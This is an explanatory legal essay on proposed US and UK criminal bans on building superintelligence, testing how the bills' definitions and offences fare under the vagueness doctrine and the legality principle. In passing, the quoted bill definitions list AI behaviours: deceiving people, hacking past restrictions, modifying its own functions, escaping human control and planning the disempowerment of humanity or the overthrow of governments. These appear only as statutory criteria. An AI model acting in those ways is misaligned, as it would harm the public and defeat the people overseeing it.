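# Criminal bans on building superintelligence: the vagueness doctrine and the legality principle

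## What a criminal ban must define, and the two rules it must satisfy

A criminal ban on superintelligence would send people to prison for building artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Lawmakers in two countries proposed such bans in September 2026. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Ban Act), with prison terms of up to 20 years. In the United Kingdom, Alex Sobel MP introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (the UK Bill), which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, with sentences of up to life in prison. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, had called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public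 firmly supports the project. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon among the other signatories. Unlike a public statement, a criminal law must define its key term.

A laboratory about to start a training run that will occupy thousands of chips for several months would ask its lawyer whether the run is a crime under a law of this kind. She would have to answer before the run starts, from the text of the statute and what the engineers can tell her. The engineers would know how much computation the run will use and have a forecast of the finished model's scores on standard tests. They would not know what else the model will be able to do, because training sets billions of numerical weights automatically and nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand. Even Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who support a prohibition,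 write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities.

### The parts of the offence

Lawyers take a crime apart into elements, each of which the prosecution must prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a guide that the research arm of the US Congress wrote for legislators, distinguishes conduct, circumstances, results and a mental state, to which the legislature attaches a penalty. Conduct means an act, or a failure to act where the law imposes a duty; bad thoughts alone are never enough. A circumstance is a fact that already exists when the person acts. If it were a crime to jaywalk at 2 p.m., jaywalking would be the conduct and the hour would be the circumstance. A result is something the act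 brings about, such as a death in homicide or damage to a computer in some hacking offences. (A federal crime also needs a link to one of Congress's constitutional powers, usually the power over interstate commerce, and a company that buys chips and sells software across the country would have trouble denying that link.)

The phrase "developing superintelligence" leaves most of this open. Development includes hiring researchers, buying chips, running small experiments, carrying out the main training run, refining the model afterward, and connecting it to other software. A statute has to specify which of these acts are crimes. It also has to specify whether a laboratory that unexpectedly finds it already has a superintelligent system commits a crime by keeping the system or by failing to report it.

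A ban can treat superintelligence as a circumstance of the offence or as its result. If the offence is possessing or deploying a superintelligent system, superintelligence is a circumstance, and someone can in principle test the system before acting. If the offence is developing one, superintelligence is a result, and there is no system to test when the training run starts. The development offence would also be complete only once the system exists, which is what the ban is meant to prevent. To step in earlier, prosecutors would have to charge an attempt, or the legislature would have to forbid precursors, meaning resources, capabilities or research activities that lead towards superintelligence. The Ban Act also forbids precursors, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary on the bill.

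A ban must also define superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A model could meet the summary's description and still fall far short of Scher and colleagues' definition.

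### The state of mind

The remaining element is mens rea, the state of mind that the prosecution must prove. Federal law has no uniform set of terms for it, so American lawyers often borrow those of the Model Penal Code, an influential model statute from the American Law Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) ranks them from most to least blameworthy:

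- Purpose: the person acts in order to bring about the result.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the result will follow, whether or not they want it.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result and takes it anyway.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have seen it.
- Strict liability: the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

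The same guide illustrates the first four with a glass that falls from a rooftop restaurant. One patron throws it at a rival fan. Another drops it into a crowd, certain that it will hit somebody but not aiming to hit anyone. A third leaves it on the ledge, aware that someone may knock it off, and a fourth leaves it there without considering that risk.

The ladder of mental states gives some odd results when applied to AI labs. An engineer who thinks a training run has a one-in-fifty chance of producing superintelligence, and hopes it will, has purpose but not knowledge. This case is realistic, since many AI companies, as Scher and colleagues note, have the stated goal of surpassing humans at all cognitive tasks. A colleague who gives the run the same odds but dreads the outcome has neither purpose nor knowledge, though she may well be reckless. That depends on whether the risk is "substantial"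 and "unjustifiable", and there is no settled practice for applying those words to training runs. This matters for the Ban Act because its criminal penalties, according to Reason, extend to reckless violations.

A drafter must also say which elements of the offense the mental state applies to. "Knowingly develops a superintelligent system" could mean that the defendant knew she was developing a system, which every engineer knows, or that she also knew it would be superintelligent, which perhaps no engineer does. Strict liability would avoid this difficulty, but legislatures mostly keep it for things like explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone who handles them can expect regulation. Most training runs produce ordinary software, so a person who starts one has no comparable warning that it will be dangerous.

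### The vagueness doctrine and the legality principle

American courts derive the vagueness doctrine from the Constitution's guarantee that the government may not take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) explains that a criminal law must give fair notice, which means it must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. It must also give police, prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. The Supreme Court has called the second requirement the more important.

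*Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, gives the extreme example of a statute that told people only not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. The people who enforce the law, rather than the legislature, would then decide what is criminal, even though hardly anyone would object to the sentiment. A loose definition of superintelligence would carry a special risk of this kind because only a few companies, all rivals, can afford the largest training runs. If several have systems of similar ability, a prosecutor could charge the one that is out of favour and leave the others alone.

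Courts nonetheless presume that an Act of Congress is valid, read it narrowly where that would cure the vagueness, and do not strike it down merely because some marginal cases are hard to classify. They are stricter when a law restricts speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia records the Supreme Court's concern that speakers who cannot tell what is banned will also avoid lawful speech. A ban that covered the publication of research would raise that concern.

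The legality principle is broader than the vagueness doctrine. *Nulla poena nullum crimen sine lege* (Kreß 2010), an encyclopedia entry whose title means "no punishment, no crime without law", divides it into four requirements. The crime must be set out in a written law, the law must be clear, judges may not extend it by analogy to conduct outside its wording, and no state may punish an act under a law it made afterwards. The principle also applies to penalties, though less strictly. A court may not impose a heavier penalty than the law provided at the time of the act.

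If the statute forbids *training* a superintelligent system, and a laboratory builds one without any new training by linking thousands of existing models into one organisation, a court could not convict on the ground that this is just as dangerous. If the authorities tighten the definition in June, a run that ended in March would remain lawful, although a laboratory that kept the model after June might commit a new offence if the law also forbids possession.

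The demand for written law is the weakest of the four internationally. Kreß finds that it is not part of the international version of the principle, because common law countries have long let judges define crimes. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) also states that an offence need not rest on a statute. Article 7 sets out the legality principle for the convention's member states, and no government may suspend it, even in war or another public emergency. It would therefore bind the United Kingdom even if the British government believed human survival was at stake. American federal law is stricter about who writes the crime. Congress must create the offence and fix the penalty, but the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may let an agency define the exact limits of the conduct by regulation, which could be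 valuable for a technology that changes every few months.

Both rules require clarity, and to much the same degree. Kreß doubts that the American standard is appreciably stricter than the international one. The American test refers to ordinary people, while the international test considers the typical person to whom the law applies and the legal advice that person can get. The international test is therefore easier to satisfy when the defendants are AI companies with lawyers on staff. The American doctrine also puts more weight on guidance for enforcers, but it does not cover retroactivity. A precise ban on training runs completed last year would give no ground for a vagueness challenge, but it would violate the legality principle and the separate clause of the US Constitution against retroactive criminal laws.

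The shared history of the two rules is less clear than reference works suggest. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the vagueness doctrine probably derives from an ancient Roman maxim. Kreß finds only rudiments of the legality principle in Roman law and credits the Latin phrase for it to Feuerbach, the German jurist who shaped the Bavarian Penal Code of 1813.

### Vague words, ambiguous words and uncertain facts

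Complaints that nobody can define superintelligence run together three different problems, and a drafter would treat each of them differently.

A vague term has no settled boundary. For example, one of the Ban Act's precursor traits is the capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, and further study can't establish what percentage counts as "greatly". An ambiguous term has a small number of fairly clear meanings. "Exceeds human performance" might refer to the average adult, the best living expert in each field, or large organisations of experts working together. A court can make the term usable by choosing one of these readings.

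Until a court chooses between the readings of an ambiguous statute, the developer is no better off than under a vague one. *Vagueness as Impossibility* criticizes the vagueness doctrine on this ground. It says that ambiguous statutes also leave people guessing and let prosecutors adopt the broadest reading, yet nobody claims that ambiguity makes a law unconstitutional. The usual protection against ambiguity is a rule of interpretation that gives the accused the benefit of the doubt. The U.S. Institute of Peace, in its commentary on a model criminal code, treats that rule as part of the legality principle. Kreß says that international law contains no such rule, although many national systems do.

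The third problem is that the facts can be hard to establish even when the standard is clear. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps engineers count to measure computation. The meaning of that limit is clear, but proving that a secretive laboratory exceeded it may take chip records, electricity data and informants, and if the proof fails, the defendant goes free. This difficulty doesn't make the law vague. A separate weakness is that the limit measures computation rather than ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted amount, so the limit already covers systems that few people would call superintelligent. And as algorithms improve, a run just under the limit produces a more capable system each year.

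Suppose Parliament or Congress adopted a flawless test for superintelligence, one that any competent examiner could apply to a finished model. A laboratory's lawyer still could not say in advance whether building a particular model would be a crime, because the fact on which guilt depends would not exist yet. *Vagueness as Impossibility* argues that the Supreme Court has generally struck down laws that make guilt depend on facts nobody can know, and generally upheld those that make it depend on facts a person can find out. On the article's theory, the first kind of law is defective because people cannot comply with it.

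The laboratory can still comply by not starting the training run. The Supreme Court has said, in a passage the Congressional Research Service quotes, that it is "not unfair to require" a person who deliberately goes close to the line to bear the risk of crossing it. I think this is the best answer defenders of the bans have. It works well for a company that sets out to build the most capable system it can, but less well for one that wants to stay clear of the line and cannot find out how far away it must stay.

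A mens rea requirement helps with uncertain facts more than with vague words. If the prosecution must prove that the engineer knew what the run would produce, her honest ignorance of the outcome protects her. The requirement does not help an engineer who knows every test score but cannot tell whether the scores amount to "superintelligence". Courts have still often treated an intent requirement as a cure for vagueness, and *Vagueness as Impossibility* makes this objection to their approach. The approach is more convincing where the statute requires proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

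### Why a crime, and not a fine or a licence

Most dangerous technologies are subject to permits, inspections and fines, and Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best approach. They argue that superintelligence is an exception because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align such a system with human values, so a licensing body would have no sound basis for approving one. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Sanders and Casar justify prison by comparing their 20-year maximum sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

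Deterrence is another reason to use criminal penalties. A company that expects enormous profits can treat a fine as a business cost, but its chief scientist would have to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat also has to work in advance, because if the feared catastrophe happened, there might be no court left to collect a fine. Deterrence makes clarity more important because, as Kreß observes, a law that aims to deter must define the crime precisely enough before anyone commits it. Engineers who cannot tell which training runs are forbidden may abandon harmless work or decide that the threat does not apply to them.

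Fines and licences raise the same problem in a milder form. American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones because the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A licence also moves the hard judgement to before the act. The laboratory applies, officials examine the plan, and any crime lies in going ahead without permission, which a person can know she is doing. The legislature still has to say who needs a licence. Scher and colleagues would set a second threshold for this, requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and exempting smaller ones.

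A government also cannot escape the legality principle by calling a punishment civil. Under Article 7, the European Court of Human Rights looks past the domestic label to the severity of the possible penalty and, above all, the nature of the offence. A severe enough "administrative" fine for building superintelligence might therefore have to be defined as clearly as an offence punishable by prison.

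## The wording of the proposed bans

A legislature can leave a word undefined when people already agree on its meaning, but people in the United States no longer agree on what "superintelligence" means. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the word generally refers to a theoretical AI that surpasses both today's models and artificial general intelligence, which is itself a theoretical system that could equal human reasoning. On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Act, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), points out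 that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

Courts normally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning. The federal government's current use of "Super Intelligence" may cover even a spam filter, while under the older usage there may be no superintelligence at all. A statute that banned "superintelligence" without defining it would leave prosecutors to choose between these meanings, so the scope of a ban depends on how the statute defines the word.

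### The Ban Act

Sanders and Casar described their ban three weeks before they introduced it, and the definition changed in between. Their summary of 3 September covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A press release from Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The bill, S. 5493, is closer to the press release and covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, adds that the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

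The main definition therefore no longer covers a system that only equals people. The change from "a broad range" to "most" narrows it further, since twenty kinds of office work might be a broad range but are hardly most of what people do with their minds. Applying "most" requires a list of tasks, and the result depends on how finely the list divides them. A system that translates superbly between a hundred languages gets credit for one task if translation is a single task, but for 4,950 if each pair of languages counts separately. The choice of tasks could affect whether a system meets the definition as much as the choice of which humans it must beat, which is what the bill's critics usually ask about.

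Neither Stan nor the Associated Press story mentions systems that someone could "easily" modify. If the bill keeps that wording, its scope is much wider. A company could commit a crime by releasing a model that falls short of the definition, because a stranger could raise the model's abilities with a few weeks of extra training. Whether that counts as easy would depend on the stranger's skill and budget.

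The definition's second branch does not compare systems with people. In the summary, it covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The introduced bill refers to "destruction or disempowerment". Meeting either branch is enough, so a system could fall under the definition while being worse than people at most things, if it was good enough at the few things needed to seize power.

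Most of the bill's reach comes from a separate provision on precursors. As Reason quotes it, a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" is one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and the developer's internal use counts as deployment. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

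A system can meet these criteria much more easily than the main definition. A poker program that bluffs well has some capacity to deceive humans, but nobody thinks it is close to superintelligence. The verbs also widen the class of possible defendants. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers possesses it, and an investor in an AI company arguably funds its models. The scope of the ban also depends heavily on whether the six traits are the whole list or only examples. Better memory and cheaper computation "could lead to" superintelligence too, so if the traits are only examples, hardly any improvement in AI is clearly lawful.

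The pause on advanced AI, by contrast, uses a numerical threshold. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training altogether. A laboratory's lawyer can check whether a training run will reach the threshold before it starts. For example, ten thousand chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would reach it in about 29 days.

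The end of the pause is harder to determine. The pause would start at once and last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Under a literal reading, a training run could go from criminal to lawful when the department filled its last vacancy, so the department would have to announce the date the pause ends. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release.

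The summary lists the same penalties for breaching the pause and the permanent ban. A person faces up to 20 years in prison, though the Associated Press story limits this to "some cases", and a company faces the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. The word "circumvent" brings back some of the uncertainty that the numerical limit had removed. If a laboratory stops a run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, the operation count alone is not enough to determine whether it has obeyed the pause or circumvented it.

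### The UK Bill

Sobel presented the UK Bill on 8 September 2026, and the government has refused to back it. ControlAI had a full draft ready by May, written with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). That draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has 42 clauses, and the version Sobel presented may differ from it in places.

Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligent system by its effect, as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not refer to human intelligence. A narrow hacking system that could shut down the army's communications might therefore meet it, while a system that proved theorems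 better than any mathematician would not if it could not cause such damage.

Whether a system can neutralise the armed forces depends partly on the armed forces. An unchanged system may stop counting as a superintelligence when the Ministry of Defence repairs its networks, or become one when the ministry neglects them. Because the state of those networks is secret, the developer cannot easily find out whether its system qualifies. Clause 3 also does not specify what resources a court should assume a system has when deciding what it "can" do. A model with money, software tools and a thousand copies of itself can do much more than the same model answering questions on a website.

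The draft then sets out three kinds of precursor, each of which counts only once the Home Secretary describes it in regulations. Precursor resources (clause 4) are essential inputs that officials can measure by quantity, capacity or throughput. The Home Secretary must include computing capacity but need not set any limit on it. Possessing a large amount of it is not a crime, but the companies that supply it may have to keep a register of their customers, report how much each receives, and notify the government if they suspect a customer of an offence.

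Precursor skills (clause 5) are abilities whose growth people would reasonably regard as a sign that superintelligence is near. The regulations must cover these four:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- persuading or deceiving people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or credit sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, staff or other resources
- designing, producing, modifying or procuring technologies that pose a substantial risk to public safety or national security.

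In each case the system must be able to act "independently", and it still counts as independent if a human contributes only nominally or merely carries out its directions. This requirement excludes much ordinary software. Some of the skills are described very broadly, however. Earning enough to "acquire services" might mean earning enough to rent a server for a week. The dangerous technologies include "vehicles" capable of causing physical harm, and since all vehicles can do so, an AI assistant that can choose and order a delivery van without help seems to have the fourth skill to a small degree. A court would probably rely on the words "substantial risk" to avoid that result.

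Precursor accelerants (clause 6) are research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible. The regulations must include among them automated AI research, meaning the goal of having AI systems do AI research "to a substantial extent" and with "material autonomy". AI research here covers everything from proposing hypotheses to designing chips. A system has material autonomy only if it determines or materially influences the goals or methods of the work and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage.

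Developers could use that last condition to avoid the ban. Suppose a thousand AI agents plan a series of experiments, and an engineer who has not read the plan clicks "approve" before each stage. Clause 5 would disregard her involvement as "nominal or perfunctory", but clause 6 has no such words. On its face, her click takes the project out of the definition of automated research. The drafters could close this gap by repeating clause 5's test in clause 6.

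### Offences and penalties in the UK draft

Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system or to facilitate its development, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either (clause 8 defines that phrase). The activity itself is the crime, so prosecutors need not wait for a superintelligent system to exist. The scope of the offence therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "facilitate".

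Clause 7 defines facilitation broadly, to include work on an accelerant and any activity designed to produce "a material improvement" in a precursor skill. Security firms train models to break into their customers' networks with permission, so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The same skill can be used to break in without permission. The firm's good purpose would not be a defence to the intentional offence, because clause 7 excludes the defences that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary code or was an adjunct to other research.

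The draft defines "material" only for clause 13, which deals with precautions. Under that definition, an improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. Clause 7 carries a much heavier penalty and uses the same phrase without defining it. The courts might apply the clause 13 definition there too, but the draft limits it to "the purposes of this section".

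Three clauses create the remaining main offences. Clause 9 forbids intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system. Clause 13 makes it an offence to ignore, without reasonable excuse, the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes. Clause 14 forbids intentionally engaging in activities that fall within the description of an accelerant, so automated AI research is an offence both under this clause and as facilitation.

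Clause 17 sets the penalties for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. An individual faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a further daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the offence continues. In sentencing, the court must consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation. It must also order the offender to forfeit relevant models, data, code, hardware and research records, including every copy, and order that these be destroyed unless investigators need them as evidence. For a company whose main asset is its model weights, the forfeiture might cost more than the fine.

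The May draft attaches some of its penalties to provisions that do not exist or that create no offence. Clause 18 applies the penalties of clause 17 to an offence under "section 14(1)", but clause 14 has no subsections. Clause 20 fines people for an offence under "section 13(7)", but clause 13(7) sets out the Home Secretary's duty to keep a risk assessment up to date. The offence of ignoring precautions is in clause 13(9), so on a literal reading it carries no penalty.

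Courts can sometimes correct an obvious drafting error. The one in clause 18 would do little harm even uncorrected, because prosecutors could charge automated AI research as facilitation under clause 7, which refers to the accelerants correctly and carries the same maximum penalty. The error in clause 20 is more serious because the legality principle also covers penalties, and the fine would depend on whether a judge was willing to read "(7)" as "(9)". Clause 20 also leaves the size of the fine to regulations.

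A third slip would change who decides what is criminal. Clause 6 lets the Home Secretary add new accelerants, each of which would at once become a crime with a possible life sentence. The drafters evidently wanted Parliament to approve each addition. They wrote, however, that this applies to regulations "under subsection (5)", which is the very subsection containing the rule, while the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). The default procedure in clause 39 would therefore apply, under which regulations stand unless Parliament objects. The corresponding rule for precursor skills, in clause 5, has the right number. (Clause 6 also misnumbers its test of material autonomy, and clause 34 points to the wrong clause for the meaning of "reporting period", with no effect on anyone's liability.)

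These mistakes could lead someone who reads the draft literally to the wrong conclusion about her own liability. They are all easy to fix, and a bill normally goes through several rounds of amendment. They don't affect whether a ban on superintelligence is possible in principle.

The draft also contains a power, in clause 29, that would give developers much clearer warning than its definitions do. The Home Secretary may order a named developer to stop an activity for up to six months if one of its systems has reached, or is approaching, a level of precursor skill that poses a material risk to national security. The order must identify the activity and state its grounds, and the developer need not have broken any rule. Disobeying without reasonable excuse carries up to two years in prison. The Home Secretary still has to apply words like "material risk", but the developer receives a specific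 instruction before anyone can punish it for continuing. However, the government can use this power only if it knows about the project in time.

### Four kinds of definition

An earlier American bill defined superintelligence without making anything a crime. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025 to set up a federal programme for testing advanced AI. A system meets the bill's definition only if it can operate on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and may be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control.

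The Sanders–Casar summary is worded much like this text, but the Ban Act as introduced applies its criteria differently. Hawley and Blumenthal treat self-modification as one of three necessary conditions, while the Ban Act treats a system's capacity to modify its own functions as a precursor trait, and one such trait is enough for a prohibition. The consequences also differ. According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. If officials misjudge the boundary in a testing programme, they can correct the assessment without anyone having gone to prison.

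The definitions in the three bills fall into four types, and each type leaves its uncertainty in different words.

| Type | Where it appears | Words that carry the uncertainty | What a developer can know before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with humans | Ban Act, main definition; Hawley–Blumenthal | "exceeds", "most domains or tasks" | A forecast of test scores |
| Dangerous effect | Ban Act, second branch; UK Bill, clause 3 | "sufficient capabilities", "can cause", "serious damage" | Very little, since the effect also depends on society's defences |
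| Precursor capability | Ban Act, six traits; UK Bill, clauses 5 and 6 | "could lead to", "greatly accelerate", "material improvement" | The purpose of the work and the abilities of earlier models |
| Measurable input | Ban Act, pause; UK Bill, clause 4 | "circumvent", in the Ban Act | The planned amount of computation |

If a ban defines superintelligence by comparison with humans, a legislature could remove most of the ambiguity by naming the reference group and publishing a list of tasks. More drafting would help much less if the ban defines it by a dangerous effect. Even if everyone agreed on what "serious damage" means, examiners could not prove conclusively that a system can defeat the armed forces unless it actually did so. They would have to rely on simulations and partial tests.

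Precursor capabilities are easier to observe, and a legislature or regulator could replace words of degree such as "greatly" and "material" with a score on a named test. Measurable inputs do not need this change, but they have the same weakness as Scher and colleagues' limit, which restricts computation rather than ability.

### Criticisms and replies

Reason's main objection to the Ban Act is that it would outlaw AI already in use. Reason cites the sponsors' statement, made when they announced the bill in September, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities as precursor traits. Reason also cites METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.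 METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

"Automate" is less clear. To automate "the process" of AI research could mean doing all of it without people, or doing any part of it. A model that still needs researchers to direct it has the trait only on the second reading, which would also cover a simple program that schedules experiments. A press release does not bind a court to either reading, although a prosecutor would quote it. The hacking trait gives a defendant less room to argue, because it does not depend on how much of a larger process the model performs.

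If Reason is right, the problem with these traits is more their breadth than their vagueness. A company that ran such a model would know it was breaking the law, so it could hardly claim a lack of notice. But if every large AI company breaks the law as soon as it takes effect, prosecutors must choose which company to charge. That comes close to the arbitrary enforcement that the vagueness doctrine is meant to prevent, even if a court would be reluctant to call a clear law vague for that reason.

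Casar has told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs. That answers the criticism of the pause, which applies only above 10²⁵ operations, but not the criticism of the precursor traits, which have no such threshold in Reason's account. In November he proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill would be narrower, but its sponsors would need to find a definition of the term elsewhere, because the Ban Act uses it once without defining it.

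A more general defence is that laws often use categories which only experts can apply. Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* attributes this defence to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, along with the warning that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. A definition is indeed not vague merely because a layperson needs help with it, but experts can help a defendant only if they broadly agree and can give their answer before she acts. The warning also counts against the Ban Act's main definition, because it implies that prosecutors could seldom rely on that definition in time.

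Other opponents object to the policy rather than the wording. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical and economic benefits because of risks that remain speculative, and that China would continue regardless. It recommends safety research and testing alongside further development. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), written on the day of the first announcement, supports a federal AI agency and is open to a pause of several years, but rejects a permanent ban by one country alone. Sanders responds to the objection about China that Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Gorbachev and that the United States could do something similar now (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). These arguments concern whether to have a ban. A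 court deciding whether the Ban Act gave fair notice would set them aside, because the wisdom of a law does not determine whether its wording is clear.

Marcus prefers a temporary measure, which would be easier to word precisely. Congress could write a two-year pause around the systems that exist at the time and revise the figures when it expired. A permanent definition has to cover machines that nobody has designed yet, which pushes drafters towards general words.

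A lawyer writing on the internet forum LessWrong in September 2025 made the opposite complaint to Reason's, arguing that a ban defined by its outcome acts too late and that a workable law needs precise thresholds for precursors. Both bills now restrict precursors, which partly answers the complaint about timing, but the complaint about thresholds still stands. The only precise threshold in either bill is the Ban Act's 10²⁵ operations, which is part of the temporary pause. The UK draft allows the Home Secretary to publish test thresholds for precursor skills, but only as non-conclusive evidence of a material improvement, so a laboratory could stay below every published figure and still face prosecution.

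## American court decisions on vague criminal laws

The US Supreme Court has been deciding vagueness cases for more than a century. They have involved turpentine dealers, bridge builders, a truck that exploded in a tunnel and a shop that sold marijuana pipes, but nothing much like an AI model. Lawyers in a prosecution under the Ban Act would have to argue by analogy, so the facts of those cases matter as much as the legal tests.

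### The basic tests

An Oklahoma law required contractors on state projects to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality". Each day of underpayment was a separate offence, punishable by a fine or three to six months in jail. A company building bridges near the town of Cleveland paid some of its labourers $3.20 a day. The state's labour commissioner insisted on $3.60, although his own survey of local employers had found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05. In *Connally v. General Const. Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court held the law void because people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The law did not specify which wage in the local range a contractor had to pay. The justices refused to pick the lowest, the highest or the average, since nothing indicated which one the legislature had meant. They found "locality" just as vague, because two people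 walking away from the bridge would be unlikely to agree on where the locality ended.

*Connally* also describes the kinds of law that survive. Some use technical terms that people in the trade know well enough to apply. Others use words with a settled meaning in older case law, even if that meaning involves a matter of degree. In the rest, the text or subject of the law supplies "a standard of some sort".

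Grayned v. City of Rockford (1972) arose from a demonstration outside an Illinois high school. A city ordinance forbade noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The Supreme Court upheld it because a judge can measure a disturbance by its effect on ordinary classes. Later courts repeat the opinion's two-part test, which requires a law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids and to give explicit standards to those who enforce it.

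The Supreme Court decided Kolender v. Lawson (1983) on the second part. California required anyone loitering on the street to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked for it. Officers had detained or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in less than two years, mostly while he was out walking. The Court struck the law down because it let each officer decide what counted as credible. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the law might have survived if it had listed the acceptable documents. A list of approved tests could likewise help a ban on superintelligence survive a vagueness challenge.

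In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a shop's claim that a village ordinance was too vague. The Illinois village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and fined violators up to $500. The owner of the Flipside, which sold records, jewellery and pipes, asked the village attorney which goods the ordinance covered. The attorney told him to clear one section of the shop "for his protection". He did, and then the shop sued. The ordinance clearly covered some of the shop's goods. The Flipside sold "roach clips", a term that anyone in that business understood, and displayed the book *The Pleasures of Cocaine* close to its pipes. Village officials gave confused testimony about which other items the ordinance covered, but the justices would not strike it down for that reason before anyone had enforced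 it.

The opinion is best known for its list of factors that make the test stricter or looser. Courts tolerate less vagueness when the penalties are criminal, and even less when a law might discourage people from exercising a constitutional right such as free speech. They tolerate more when the law regulates business, because a company can be expected to read the rules before it acts and may be able to ask an agency what they mean. A law is also more likely to survive if it requires intent. Rice writes in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that such pronouncements promised "a much-needed dose of clarity".

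These factors are less clear for the Ban Act because they point in different directions. A 20-year sentence calls for the strict version of the test. But the most likely defendants are large companies with legal departments, which is the usual reason for applying the lenient version. A company's ability to ask an agency for clarification depends on a Department of Artificial Intelligence that does not exist yet. The Supreme Court in *Hoffman Estates* called the effect on constitutional rights perhaps the most important factor, so the strictness of the test could depend heavily on whether building an AI system counts as speech.

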